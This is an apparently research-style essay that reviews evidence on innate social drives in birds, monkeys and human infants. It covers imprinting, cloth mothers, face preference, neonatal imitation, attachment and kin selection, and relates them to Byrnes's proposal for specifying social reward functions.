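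The American ethologist Jack Hailman asked how much of the preference is present at hatching. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, he studied a related species, identified the bill as the main component of the stimulus and then varied its shape. In a longer study in 1967, he found that newly hatched laughing gull chicks responded about equally to models of their own species and of herring gulls. After about a week in the nest, they preferred models of their own species, and their aim had improved with practice. The inborn part of the response is therefore cruder than an experiment on week-old chicks would suggest, and much of the later refinement probably comes from being fed by the parents.

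The inborn trigger also differs from the parent's actual appearance. Tinbergen and Perdeck found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with three white bands near its end than at a parent's bill. Later experiments gave little support to their suggestion that the rod resembled the bill as a crouching chick first sees it. There is some evidence that chicks also prefer food that is thin, red and striped. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* reports that tern chicks pecked less at a plain red beak, which adults have in the breeding season, than at a red beak with a black tip, which adults have in winter. Anyone who tried to deduce these triggers from what would be useful to the chick would have got several of them wrong.

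### Imprinting

Unlike begging, which is mainly about food, imprinting is about company, and it is probably the best-specified social drive in any animal. *Attraction to Motion (2005)*, a short article in *PLOS Biology*, describes Lorenz's finding that incubator-hatched geese attached themselves to the first moving thing they saw within 36 hours of hatching. In the best-known case, this was Lorenz's boots.

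Later researchers worked mostly with domestic chicks. A chick can walk soon after hatching, and an experimenter can hatch it in darkness so that the first thing it sees is the one being tested. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting (2021)* states that 15 minutes of exposure is enough for a chick to develop a learned preference for a conspicuous object.

Chicks will also work to see such an object, which suggests that seeing it is rewarding. The egg experiments lack this evidence. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers showed chicks a red or a yellow stimulus and then let them press a pedal to see either color. After 60 minutes of exposure, the chicks pressed for the familiar color, but after 15 minutes they pressed for the new one. McCabe suggests that this brief preference for slight novelty leads a chick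 to look at its mother from several sides and so learn that the different views belong to one hen.

The first sign that imprinting involves more than learning came from surgery. Gabriel Horn's group in Cambridge found that a region of the chick's forebrain, now called the IMM, is necessary for imprinting. When researchers destroyed it, chicks trained on a colored box or cylinder lost their preference. Chicks trained on a stuffed jungle fowl, the presumed ancestor of the chicken, lost only part of their preference, so something other than the learned memory was attracting them to the fowl.

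Mark Johnson and Horn then tested which feature of the fowl attracted chicks. *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* (Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara, 2019) reports that chicks that had never seen a hen showed no preference between a whole stuffed fowl and a fowl's head mounted on a box, or between the whole fowl and one with its large parts in the wrong places but its head intact. They did prefer the whole fowl to a box covered with small, scrambled pieces of its skin. Johnson and Horn concluded that the trigger was in the head. Most of this evidence was a lack of preference, which an insensitive test could also produce.

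Rosa-Salva and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They placed each chick in a running wheel between two stuffed ducks, one with its head covered and the other with its wings covered. Of 11 chicks, 10 ran farther toward the duck with the visible head, and on average 66 percent of the running was toward it. With two stuffed polecats, which prey on chickens, 14 chicks showed no preference. The visible head may have attracted them while the predator frightened them, but the experiment used too few chicks to settle this.

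These chicks needed some stimulation before they showed the preference. Johan Bolhuis, Johnson and Horn had found that early experience affects whether and when the preference develops, and handling or a period of running can be enough to bring it out. Rosa-Salva and colleagues played the chicks rhythmic music in the dark, in four 45-minute sessions. The music evidently did not teach the chicks what a head looks like.

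Movement is a second trigger. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) hatched 765 chicks in darkness and gave each one a six-minute choice between two animations of 13 moving points of light (*Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*). The chicks preferred points marking the joints of a walking hen to the same points rotating as a rigid object and to points moving at random. They had no preference between the walking hen and a walking cat, or between the hen and a version that shifted each point but kept its movement. The trigger therefore seems to be semi-rigid motion, in which some points keep a fixed distance from each other while others do not. Animals with a skeleton move like this, and a chick in a nest will normally see its mother do so long before it sees a cat.

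*Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals* (Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues, 2024) found that other features, including redness and large size, also attract chicks. Genes affect how the attraction develops. *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli* (2017) compared three breeds and found that during the first five minutes of the test, the chicks as a whole preferred a stuffed hen to a scrambled one, with no significant difference between breeds. Over the whole test the breeds diverged, so a researcher who recorded only the total would have concluded that two of the three had no inborn preference.

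### How Byrnes's sketch compares

The chick experiments support the general plan Byrnes sketches in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, in which a crude inborn detector trains a predictor to recognize the mother. Vallortigara and colleagues describe two independent systems, one that directs the young bird toward the right class of object and one that learns the individual's features. The detectors are as crude as Byrnes supposed, and the pedal experiment supports the link to reward.

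According to McCabe, the sensitive period typically lasts several days, not three hours, though its length varies a great deal. Imprinting can end it, because a chick attached to one object avoids others. The ability to learn may last longer than the willingness to approach. Researchers imprinted chicks on a green or a blue ball, then reversed the preference by keeping them with the other color for long enough. In later experiments, chicks that had switched tended to return to their first attachment over time. Byrnes's permanently frozen predictor could not produce the reversal, and a predictor that simply overwrote its old settings would not produce the return to the first attachment.

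Continued learning would also resolve the objection from Byrnes's reader about a changing visual system. Chicks can update what they recognize when an imprinted object changes gradually. Their early interest in slightly new views and their tendency to group views seen in quick succession would help.

A more important difference concerns the detector's job, which in Byrnes's sketch is mainly to supply a training signal. Chicks also imprint on plain boxes and cylinders, which have no head and need not move like an animal. Perhaps there is a second, much less selective detector, or perhaps chicks can imprint on a conspicuous object without a training signal. One of the network models that McCabe reviews needs no such signal, because its connections become stronger when the units at both ends are active together. Whatever the chick sees for long enough therefore becomes linked to approach. A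 separate, direct path from simple features to approach carries the inborn preferences. The model reproduces a sensitive period that imprinting ends, and it fits the surgical result, since chicks without an IMM could still approach the stuffed fowl through the direct path. Byrnes allows for something similar when he suggests that the crude detector might stay involved after training.

If this model is right, imprinting solves the symbol grounding problem more simply than Byrnes proposed. The genes don't have to supply a label for "mother", because in the first days of life in the nest, the mother is nearly always the most conspicuous thing nearby. A machine with the same rule would imprint on whatever was in front of it when it was switched on.

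### Cloth and wire mothers

Chicks find most of their own food, so being fed is an unlikely reason for them to follow a hen. But a monkey's mother provides both milk and company, and in the 1950s many psychologists thought that infants came to love their mothers because they associated them with food. Ordinary observation could not test this, because the mother always came with the milk.

In an experiment described in *The Nature of Love* (1958), the American psychologist Harry Harlow separated the effects of feeding and soft contact on infant monkeys' affection for their mothers. He took eight rhesus monkeys from their mothers soon after birth and gave each infant two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. The wire mother held the milk for four of the infants, and the cloth mother held it for the other four. If affection came from feeding, each group should have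 preferred the mother that fed it. But both groups spent most of their time clinging to the cloth mother, and the infants fed by the wire mother went to her to drink and then left.

Clinging alone doesn't show that the cloth is rewarding, because soft cloth could set it off as a reflex. In Harlow's other tests, infants frightened by a mechanical toy ran to the cloth mother, and many then calmed down enough to look at the toy. He also put infants in a box where they could press a lever to open a window. They pressed about as often to see the cloth mother as to see another monkey, but no more often for the wire mother than for an empty chamber. Like the chicks with their pedal, they were using an action that is not part of a clinging reflex. By then, however, the infants could have learned to value the sight of the cloth mother from the feel of the cloth.

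Milk and warmth were rewarding as well as soft contact. In later experiments by Harlow and Stephen Suomi, infants offered two cloth mothers preferred the one that gave milk, and for the first few weeks they preferred a warm wire mother to a cool cloth one. The second comparison resembles Baerends's method of setting one feature against another, and it shows that the weight given to each feature changes with age. A face was not necessary. One infant spent its first six months with a cloth mother whose head was a blank wooden ball. When Harlow gave it mothers with painted faces, it kept turning the heads around to see only the smooth backs.

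Harlow's monkeys became attached to the cloth mother, but they grew up with severe social problems, and many could not mate or care for their own young. Other parts of normal social development evidently depend on experiences that a cloth mother cannot provide. *The Transmitter*'s "Soft touch quells loneliness in mice" describes recent work on a similar role for touch in mice.

### What "instinct" and "drive" explain

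Critics of ethology accepted many of these observations but doubted the explanations. In a 1953 critique of Lorenz's theory of instinct, the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected that researchers who call a behavior innate stop there, when they should go on to study how it develops. Raising an animal alone shows only that the behavior doesn't need the experiences the experimenter has removed. The animal still has experience of its own body and of the egg or womb it developed in.

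McCabe reports that ducklings can acquire a preference for the maternal call of their own species after hatching only if they heard the calls of embryos while still in the egg. An experimenter who isolated ducklings only from hatching onward would have missed this requirement and called the preference innate.

Lorenz replied that a behavior fitted to its environment must contain information about that environment, which can come only from the evolution of the species or the experience of the individual. Isolation experiments can distinguish these two sources. If a male stickleback raised alone attacks red objects, it could not have learned from experience that rival males are red. Lehrman answered in 1970 that Lorenz had confused the question of where natural selection has acted with the question of how the behavior develops in each animal.

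The running-wheel experiment with chicks suggests that Lehrman and Lorenz were both partly right. The chicks' preference for heads depends on earlier stimulation, as Lehrman would have expected. But music in the dark contains no information about heads, so the form of the preference must have another source, as Lorenz argued. A designer can therefore safely take "set by the genes" to describe where the form of a rule comes from, but not to mean that the rule will appear in an agent regardless of its early experience.

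Lorenz had compared a drive to water collecting in a tank until a releaser opens the valve. The British ethologist Robert Hinde argued around 1960 that people who used such models were mistaking a metaphor for a mechanism. A bird may stop building its nest because of the sight and feel of the finished nest, rather than because it has used up its nest-building energy. Hinde also doubted that a drive is a single thing. When the psychologist Neal Miller measured rats' thirst by how much they drank, how fast they pressed a lever for water, and how much bitter quinine they would tolerate in it, the three measures didn't rise and fall together.

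Miller defended the concept of drive because it leaves fewer relations to describe. If three conditions, such as dry food, a salt injection and hours without water, each affect three kinds of behavior, there are nine relations. With a single variable called thirst between the conditions and the behaviors, there are six. This works only if the behaviors change together, which Hinde questioned. Even Lehrman had used the word "drive" more than a decade before his critique, when he and Noble set out in *Egg Recognition by the Laughing Gull* to find the cues that the gull uses in satisfying its "incubation drive".

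The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that incentive motivation has since largely replaced drives as an explanation of behavior. On that view, an animal's behavior depends on how attractive it currently finds a stimulus, which can change with its internal state. *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher order behavior* argues that high-level motives don't directly cause complex behavior, but emerge from underlying mental computations. Neither criticism rules out a reward function that responds to a trigger and depends on the state of the body, since such a function involves no accumulating energy and describes the underlying computation. A single reward function for "attachment" is more doubtful, because Harlow's monkeys responded to softness, warmth, milk and familiarity, and there may be a separate rule for each.

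### The 2025 case for a primary social drive

Many mid-twentieth-century psychologists counted hunger and thirst as primary drives and sociability as an acquired one. In *The case for a primary social drive*, Christoffersen (2025) collects their criteria. A primary drive must have a physiological component and survival value for the species, it must not depend on pairing with another reward, and behavior must vary with deprivation and satiation. He argues that the social drive meets all four.

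Harlow's wire mother is good evidence on pairing, at least for food. For deprivation, the Harvard Gazette's *Is social connection a basic need like food, water* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers isolated mice for several days and then reunited them, hypothesizing that social need works like hunger or thirst. *Neural mechanisms of social homeostasis* (Matthews and Tye, 2019) also treats social connection as an "innate need". A burst of sociability after isolation would fit this view, although an isolated animal has also gone without warmth, touch and novelty. Christoffersen's criteria can show that some social drive is primary but not what triggers it, since a drive for soft contact and a drive for approval could both meet them.

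The chick is still the best-specified case, but the specification is uneven. Researchers know several of the triggers and a good deal about the timing, but much less about strength. The chicks that divided their running 66 to 34 between two ducks showed which one they preferred, but not how much food or warmth they would have given up to be near either. A titration like Baerends's, with company on one side of the nest and food on the other, could in principle measure this, though it would give only a rate of exchange between the two rewards.

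The tie to learned concepts is the hardest entry to fill. The most suggestive result comes from an experiment that exposed ducklings for about 30 minutes to a moving object made of two halves, which matched in shape or color for some ducklings and differed for others. McCabe reports that the ducklings later preferred new objects with the same relation between the halves, so imprinting can attach to something more abstract than a particular appearance. But a duckling can see whether two halves match, while the contempt in Rita's remark about politics is not visible in this way. An experimenter also could not make a series of remarks that differed only in contempt, because how insulting each one was would depend on what the listener had already learned about Rita.

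## Infant behavior: what is present before much learning

Byrnes thinks the wish to be admired is innate partly because it appears so early. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he expects parents to agree that children crave respect from a remarkably young age, even when respect makes no visible difference to their lives. Early onset is evidence of innateness because learning takes time. A baby who follows a face with its eyes minutes after birth has had almost no chance to learn that faces come with milk. The argument is much weaker for a three-year-old who shows off for visitors, because the child has had three years to learn that treats follow smiles.

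But even newborns have already learned some things. In 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer gave ten babies, none more than three days old, a nipple wired to a tape player. By changing the pauses between bursts of sucking, a baby could choose between a recording of its own mother and one of another woman. Eight of the ten shifted their pauses toward those that played their mother's voice, so hearing it was apparently rewarding. Genes can't specify one woman's voice, so the babies must have learned it, most likely in the womb.

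Innate responses can also appear late. Sexual attraction is the obvious example. Gene Sackett found another in 1966, when he raised infant monkeys alone and showed them slides. At first a picture of a threatening monkey had no special effect, but at about two and a half months it began to frighten them, although they had never met another monkey.

Early onset is therefore most persuasive as evidence of innateness when the baby responds to something it could not have experienced before birth, a condition that faces meet much better than voices.

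### Faces

Carolyn Goren, Merrill Sarty and Paul Wu (1975) tested 40 newborns at a median age of nine minutes. They moved a head-shaped board slowly in an arc in front of each baby. The board was blank or showed a simple drawing of a face or one of two scrambled versions. The babies turned their heads and eyes farther to follow the face than the other boards. Mark Johnson, John Morton and colleagues repeated the basic result in 1991 with babies in their first hour, and found that this tendency to follow faces farther declined during the second month. According to *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years*, the preference for faces returns by about five months.

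Morton and Johnson explained this pattern with two systems. An inborn mechanism below the cortex contains rough information about how eyes and a mouth are arranged and turns the newborn toward faces. A second system, in the cortex, learns about the faces the baby then sees and gradually takes over. Johnson had earlier studied imprinting with Horn, and the theory has the same structure as the account of the chick's attraction to a hen's head.

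Francesca Simion, Viola Macchi Cassia, Chiara Turati and their colleagues proposed that newborns prefer faces because their visual system is more sensitive to the upper part of the visual field, not because of an inborn preference for faces themselves. In 2002 they found that newborns preferred geometric patterns with more elements in the upper half to the same patterns upside down. In 2004 they rearranged the features in photographs of faces. Newborns looked longer at a scrambled face with most of its features near the top than at one with most near the bottom, and showed no preference between a normal face and a top-heavy scrambled one.

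In experiments published in 2005, Teresa Farroni, Johnson and colleagues found that newborns preferred an upright face-like pattern when its features were dark on a light background, but not when they were light on dark. Putting a dark spot inside each light feature, like an iris in the white of an eye, restored the preference. With photographs, newborns preferred upright faces lit from above but not faces lit from below. Reversing the contrast doesn't change how top-heavy a pattern is, so a preference for top-heavy patterns can't be the whole explanation. Defenders of that explanation could add a preference for dark elements on a light background, but the combined rule would describe a face in daylight quite well, and they would then disagree with their critics mostly about why the rule evolved.

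Vincent Reid and colleagues (2017) tried to exclude experience after birth by testing fetuses. They shone three dots of light through the abdomens of pregnant women and used ultrasound to watch 39 fetuses in the last third of pregnancy. The fetuses turned their heads more often toward two dots above one than toward one dot above two. Critics questioned the statistics and whether the dots would remain distinct after passing through so much tissue. The result also doesn't distinguish a preference for faces from a preference for top-heavy patterns, because two dots above one is both face-like and top-heavy.

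Yoichi Sugita (2008) gave stronger evidence that a preference for faces doesn't require having seen any. He raised monkeys for 6 to 24 months without letting them see a face, and they still preferred pictures of faces to pictures of other objects. They showed no preference between human and monkey faces. After a month of seeing only human or only monkey faces, they were good at telling apart faces of that species but not of the other. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* similarly describes human infants as starting with a coarsely tuned system that experience narrows to the faces around them.

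According to a 2023 review, *The Role of Talking Faces in Infant Language Learning*, it is still unclear whether newborns prefer faces as such or some simpler visual feature of them. The designer of a learning system may not have to choose between the two. In a nursery, a face detector and a detector for dark, top-heavy patterns would respond to nearly the same things, and either could direct the system to the right examples. They would differ if the system spent its first days facing an American power outlet, because the outlet's two slots above a round hole form a top-heavy pattern but are not a face.

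Whether seeing a face is rewarding or only triggers a reflex matters more for a reward function. Gail Walton and colleagues reported in 1992 that babies 12 to 36 hours old sucked more to see a video of their mother's face than to see a stranger's. This suggests that seeing their mother's face was rewarding, but they had already had time to learn it.

### Imitation

A baby needs only a face detector to follow a face, but to copy someone sticking out their tongue, it has to match the tongue it sees to its own, which it can only feel. If newborns could do this, their genes would be supplying a link between other people's bodies and their own, and an innate circuit could use that link to respond to other people's feelings.

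Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported in 1977 that newborns can imitate facial gestures. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes one of their experiments, in which six infants aged 12 to 17 days first saw a passive face for 90 seconds. An adult then stuck out his tongue, opened his mouth or pushed out his lips, four times in 15 seconds, and the infant had 20 seconds to respond. Judges who watched the videos without knowing what the infant had seen ranked the gestures by how likely the infant was to be copying them, and they did better than chance.

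Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016) ran a much larger test in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*. They recruited 106 infants and showed them 11 displays at about one, three, six and nine weeks of age. Nine were facial, hand or vocal gestures, and two were objects that moved like a face (a spoon poking out of a tube and an opening box). The researchers could then compare how much infants stuck out their tongues when shown a protruding tongue and when shown the other displays.

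Across nine gestures and four ages, the 64 infants with enough data to follow over time never made the matching gesture significantly more often than they made it in response to every other display. They stuck out their tongues more often at a protruding tongue than at seven of the other displays, including the spoon, but about as often at an open mouth, a happy face and a sad face. When Oostenbroek and colleagues compared the tongue only with the open mouth, as many earlier experimenters had done, the same data appeared to show imitation at one and nine weeks.

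Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, took this as evidence that humans learn to imitate (Heyes (2016), in *Imitation*). In reply, Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018) listed 11 flaws in the study in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*. The sessions were long and tiring, some infants were drowsy, and only 25 of the 106 completed every display at every age. Newborns can't produce some of the sounds tested, such as "ee". The infants also saw each gesture for 30 seconds at most, and an earlier review had found that studies with short displays often failed. When Meltzoff and colleagues reanalyzed the data, they found imitation of tongue protrusion at all four ages. A later paper, *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020), called that analysis "statistically liberal". Another defense, *Positive evidence for neonatal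 imitation*, points out that most of the studies with null results tested infants who were more than a week old.

Some of these objections apply to the 1977 experiment as well, since its infants were at least 12 days old and saw each gesture for 15 seconds at a time. Drowsiness and fatigue could hide a small effect, but the infants were alert enough to respond differently to a tongue and a spoon, so something else must explain why they did not respond differently to a tongue and a smile. Perhaps a lively face excites young babies, and excited babies stick out their tongues. Susan Jones found in 2006 that four-week-olds also did this when they heard music. But Oostenbroek and colleagues note that faces making sounds did not have the same effect, which this explanation does not account for.

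Vincini, Jhang and colleagues (2017), in *Neonatal Imitation*, concluded that the question of whether newborns imitate "is not settled". The answer matters little for specifying social drives. Even if Meltzoff and colleagues are right about the reanalysis, only one gesture, tongue protrusion, is well supported. A circuit for compassion would need to recognize pain, fear and joy in other people, and an inborn tendency to copy tongue protrusion would help very little with that.

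### Helpers and hinderers

In a 2007 study, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character then pushed it up from below, and another pushed it down from above. When the infants could reach for either character, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. This preference looked like the beginning of morality. If it is innate, a drive can respond to kindness between third parties, which requires some understanding of what the climber wants.

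*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* proposed a simpler explanation. The climber had bounced happily at the top of the hill, so infants might have liked whichever character they associated with bouncing. When the experimenters changed where the climber bounced, the infants' choices changed too. Hamlin (2015) replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* that the climber's eyes mattered. In her experiments, infants preferred the helper when the climber looked steadily up the hill, which made its goal clear, but not when its eyes rolled freely.

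Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the effect. In a related study, 75 percent of nine-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped another open a box. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) tried to replicate that result twice in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* and failed both times. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) ran the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

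The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium in which many laboratories run the same infant experiment. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants on the hill experiment and analyzed data from 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. About 49 percent chose the helper. In a control version, where the characters pushed an object with no apparent goal, about 56 percent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

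Hamlin took part in the ManyBabies study, and she and her co-authors have not abandoned the original claim. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), including Hamlin, argue that the result could reflect the phenomenon, this particular method, or something else, such as the effects of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) tested 24 infants over video calls with a different story, in which a bear drops a ball and one rabbit returns it while another runs off with it. When both rabbits appeared on the screen, 22 of the infants looked longer at the helper, for an average of 10.1 seconds against 6.6.

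However, a single out-of-character act by a rabbit was enough to weaken or eliminate the preference. When that act followed four consistent ones, only 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, and Woo and colleagues' main statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether any preference remained. When it came first, they found no sign of a preference.

Woo and colleagues also cite meta-analyses in which the preference remains when the failed replications are included. Those analyses depend partly on small published studies, which are more likely to be published when they succeed, so the ManyBabies result deserves more weight for the hill experiment. It doesn't rule out a preference in the ball story. But McMillan and colleagues point out that longer looking could equally mean surprise, interest or confusion rather than liking. An 11-month-old could also have learned to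 like helpers from 11 months of being helped. A designer has no good reason at present to include an inborn liking for third-party kindness in a list of human drives.

### Attachment as a control system

The evidence about infants' ties to their own caregivers is much better. In *Attachment* (1969), the British psychiatrist John Bowlby described those ties in terms unusually close to a functional specification. He borrowed from ethology and control engineering, and the system he described works somewhat like a thermostat. Its set goal is a certain degree of closeness to the caregiver. It is activated by distance from her, by threats such as a loud noise or a stranger, and by pain, tiredness or illness. The infant then cries, crawls after her or clings. Once the infant is close enough, the system switches off and the infant goes back to playing. The more strongly the system was activated,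 the more closeness it takes to switch it off. A mildly uneasy infant may only need to see its mother, while a terrified one may need to be in her arms for some time.

A simple version of this rule is:

discomfort = the larger of 0 and (distance − tolerated distance)

Suppose, with invented figures, that an infant tolerates being up to 5 meters from its mother when calm and up to 1 meter when a stranger is in the room. If she is 3 meters away, the calm infant's discomfort is 0, so it plays. When a stranger enters, the infant's discomfort rises to 2, although neither it nor its mother has moved, so it goes to her.

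This differs from the company reward, under which an infant gains from every moment with its caregiver and should never leave. But Mary Ainsworth, Bowlby's colleague, observed that infants use the mother as a secure base, leaving to explore and returning when something alarms them. Curiosity could also explain why an infant leaves a mother whose company is always rewarding, but then a stranger's arrival would have to weaken curiosity or make company more valuable to explain why the infant returns. Either way, the behavior shows that the value of closeness depends on threat, which is one of the entries a designer has to fill in.

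Bowlby's description doesn't rule out other explanations. Like the company and parting rewards, pleasure in contact, relief from discomfort or a reflex could produce the same movements. The set goal is also closeness to a particular person, so the baby must first have some way to pick out that person. Bowlby thought that babies direct these behaviors at almost anyone in the first months, and mostly at one or a few familiar people from about six months on.

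### What the system needs from other people

Distance alone is too simple a measure of closeness, because babies also react when a mother who is nearby stops responding. In 1978 Edward Tronick and colleagues asked mothers to play face to face with their babies, then to keep looking at them with a still, unresponsive face for a few minutes. The babies typically smiled and tried to get a response, and when that failed they looked away and grew subdued or upset. A 2009 meta-analysis by Judi Mesman and colleagues confirmed the basic pattern. Babies smiled less, looked at their mothers less and were more distressed during the still face, and some of the distress remained when the mothers started playing again.

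The mother was close and visible throughout, so Bowlby's system should have been inactive if distance were its only input. The still face might be upsetting in itself, or the babies might be upset because she stopped responding to them. Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen tried to separate these explanations in 1985 by letting mothers and babies interact over live video, then replaying the mother's part of the recording. Her face was as lively as before, but she was no longer responding to the baby, and the babies became unhappy. Later attempts to repeat this had mixed results. Even a clear result would not show whether babies find responsiveness rewarding from the start or have learned to expect it.

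Children raised in institutions show what happens when responsive care by the same people is missing for much longer. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, led by Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah, studied 136 children between 6 and 31 months old living in Romanian institutions. The researchers randomly assigned half to foster families and left the other half in ordinary institutional care. At three and a half years, about 49 percent of the foster group had secure attachments, compared with 18 percent of those left in institutional care and 65 percent of local children who had never lived in an institution. Children who moved to a foster family before age two did better than those who moved later.

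Random assignment makes it unlikely that the foster families simply received healthier children. But foster care also improved food, stimulation and much else, so we can't tell from the experiment which change mattered. In the British residential nurseries that Barbara Tizard studied in the 1970s, children had good food, toys and kind staff, but by the age of four and a half each had had about 50 different caregivers. Many were clingy or overly friendly with strangers. The comparison wasn't randomized, but it suggests that attachment needs, among other things, a stable set of people.

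The timing of early experience matters as well. Michael Rutter and colleagues followed children whom British families had adopted from Romanian institutions. Unusual friendliness toward strangers was more common among those who had spent more than six months in an institution, and in some of them it lasted into adulthood. This fits a sensitive period, though lasting damage from early deprivation could look similar. For a designer, copying the reward function correctly might not be enough, because the same drive could produce a very different adult if the machine met 50 trainers in its first years.

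### Wariness of strangers

Most infants a few months old will smile at almost anyone. In the second half of the first year, many become wary of adults they don't know, especially if the adult comes close or picks them up. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes uses this wariness to practice thinking about how an innate circuit could work with learned knowledge. He doesn't feel strongly that the mechanism he proposes is the one humans have.

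A crude inborn detector in the brainstem uses sight, sound and smell to respond to any adult human. By default, its signal produces fear. But the circuit also receives predictions from Thought Assessors, which learn from experience. If they strongly predict safety or affection, the circuit follows those predictions instead.

When an infant first meets a stranger, the detector responds, the predictors make no particular prediction, and the infant is afraid. The predictors learn from this, so at a second meeting they already predict fear. Suppose that this time the stranger stays for a while and plays. Nothing bad happens, a new toy leads other predictors to predict fun, and the circuit switches from fear to relaxation. The predictors learn to associate this person with being relaxed, so at the third meeting they predict safety as soon as the person appears, and the fear doesn't start.

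This is a simple answer to the symbol grounding problem. The genes only need to specify roughly what an adult human is like, not who is a stranger, and experience removes the fear one person at a time. But as it stands, the sketch predicts that two-month-olds should also fear strangers. Byrnes would have to add that the circuit matures later, as the fear of threatening faces did in Sackett's monkeys.

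A rival explanation needs no detector for humans. The psychologist Donald Hebb argued in 1946 that animals fear things that resemble something familiar but differ from it in some way. An infant would become wary of strangers once it had learned its family's faces well enough to notice that a new face is different. This explains the late onset without an extra assumption. Both explanations fit the friendliness of many children from institutions. In Byrnes's version, dozens of harmless caregivers would have trained the children's predictors to treat adults in general as safe. In Hebb's, so many familiar faces would leave no clear pattern for a stranger's face to differ from.

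In 1976, Jeanne Brooks and Michael Lewis found evidence that favors Byrnes. They introduced infants to an unfamiliar child, an unfamiliar adult of normal height and an unfamiliar adult as short as the child. The infants were wary of both adults but friendly to the child. A child's face differs from a parent's at least as much as another adult's does, so Hebb's account predicts at least as much fear of the child. However, the infants might also have learned to be wary of unfamiliar adults because adults pick them up and give them injections.

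A better test would use something that isn't human. Researchers could let infants grow familiar with a slow, quiet household robot that has no face, voice or human smell, and then replace it with a different model. They would first use looking times to check that infants find the two robots about as different as they find their mother and a stranger. Hebb's account predicts that infants will become wary of the new robot at about the age when they become wary of strangers. Byrnes's mechanism predicts no such wariness, because nothing about the robot would set off a detector for adult humans.

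## Evolutionary theory: which drives should exist

Evolutionary theory can suggest which drives to look for. An infant's wariness of strangers, for example, makes sense if unfamiliar adults sometimes killed infants among our ancestors, as they do in several other primates. If a problem recurred over many generations, ancestors who were born wanting whatever solved it would have left more descendants, who should want it too. Researchers work out what such a drive would have to respond to, then check whether living people respond to it.

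Needing allies doesn't explain why people should have a social drive, since a clever animal could work out that need for itself. Byrnes answers that humans plan poorly, especially when young. People who cannot feel pain are often careless about injuries even when they know the consequences, so knowing that something matters is a poor substitute for wanting it. He thinks a similar reason explains why people care about approval for its own sake. But his answer applies to nearly anything useful, so we can't use it to determine which useful things have their own drives.

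### What selection favors and what a brain can reward

Natural selection favors genes whose carriers leave more surviving descendants. A brain could not use this as its reward function, because a person's number of grandchildren is known decades too late for the brain to learn from it. The reward has to depend on signals that the nervous system can detect and that correlated with having descendants in our evolutionary past, such as sweetness or the look of a baby.

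The signal that triggers a drive can occur even when responding to it won't leave the animal more descendants. Many nesting birds feed any chick in their nest, and cuckoos exploit this by laying their eggs there. Selection favored birds that raised their own young, but the rule in the bird's brain is closer to "feed whatever is begging in the nest." We therefore can't infer what triggers a drive from its function alone. Computer simulations can search for reward functions that selection would favor, but the programmer still has to decide what the simulated animal can sense.

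### Hamilton's rule

The best-known prediction about social drives comes from the British biologist William Hamilton, who showed in 1964 how a gene for helping relatives can spread even if it costs the helper offspring. In its usual form, his rule is that helping pays when

r × B > C

C is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and B is the number the recipient gains. The relatedness r is roughly the probability that the helper and the recipient inherited the same copy of a gene from a recent common ancestor. For full siblings it is 1/2, because whichever parent gave you the gene had a one in two chance of also giving it to your sister.

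Suppose that helping your sister means you have one fewer child and she has three more. The gene for helping loses one child's worth of copies through you and gains 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 through her, so it spreads. If she has only two more children, the gene neither gains nor loses copies overall. The gene therefore spreads when a full sibling gains more than two children for each one you lose, or when a half sibling, with r = 1/4, gains more than four.

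A mother is equally related to all her children, so selection favors mothers who want one child to help another whenever the help adds more to the recipient's fitness than it takes from the helper's. If helping lowers one child's fitness by 1 and raises its full sibling's by 1.5, the mother's inclusive fitness rises but the helper's falls. *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures* (Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues, 2016) uses this conflict to argue that children can't simply rely on their mother to tell them how to treat each other. Words for relatives are also imprecise. In English, an aunt may be your father's sister or his brother's wife, who is usually not genetically related to you.

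Hamilton's rule predicts when a gene will spread, but it doesn't specify how a brain should decide whom to help. A brain cannot directly detect relatedness (r), and nobody can count how many fewer children they will have because of a favor. People can follow the rule without representing any of its terms. *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs*, a large Finnish population study, found that people's choices about which incestuous relationships to avoid closely matched the theory's predictions. The study acknowledges that it gives no insight into the mechanism, which could include cultural norms.

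### How a child might recognize a sibling

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) argue in *The architecture of human kin detection* that a child could not learn from scratch which cues indicate a sibling, because it would have to know who its siblings were to check whether a cue worked. The genes must therefore specify some cues in advance. Byrnes raises the same difficulty about learned concepts.

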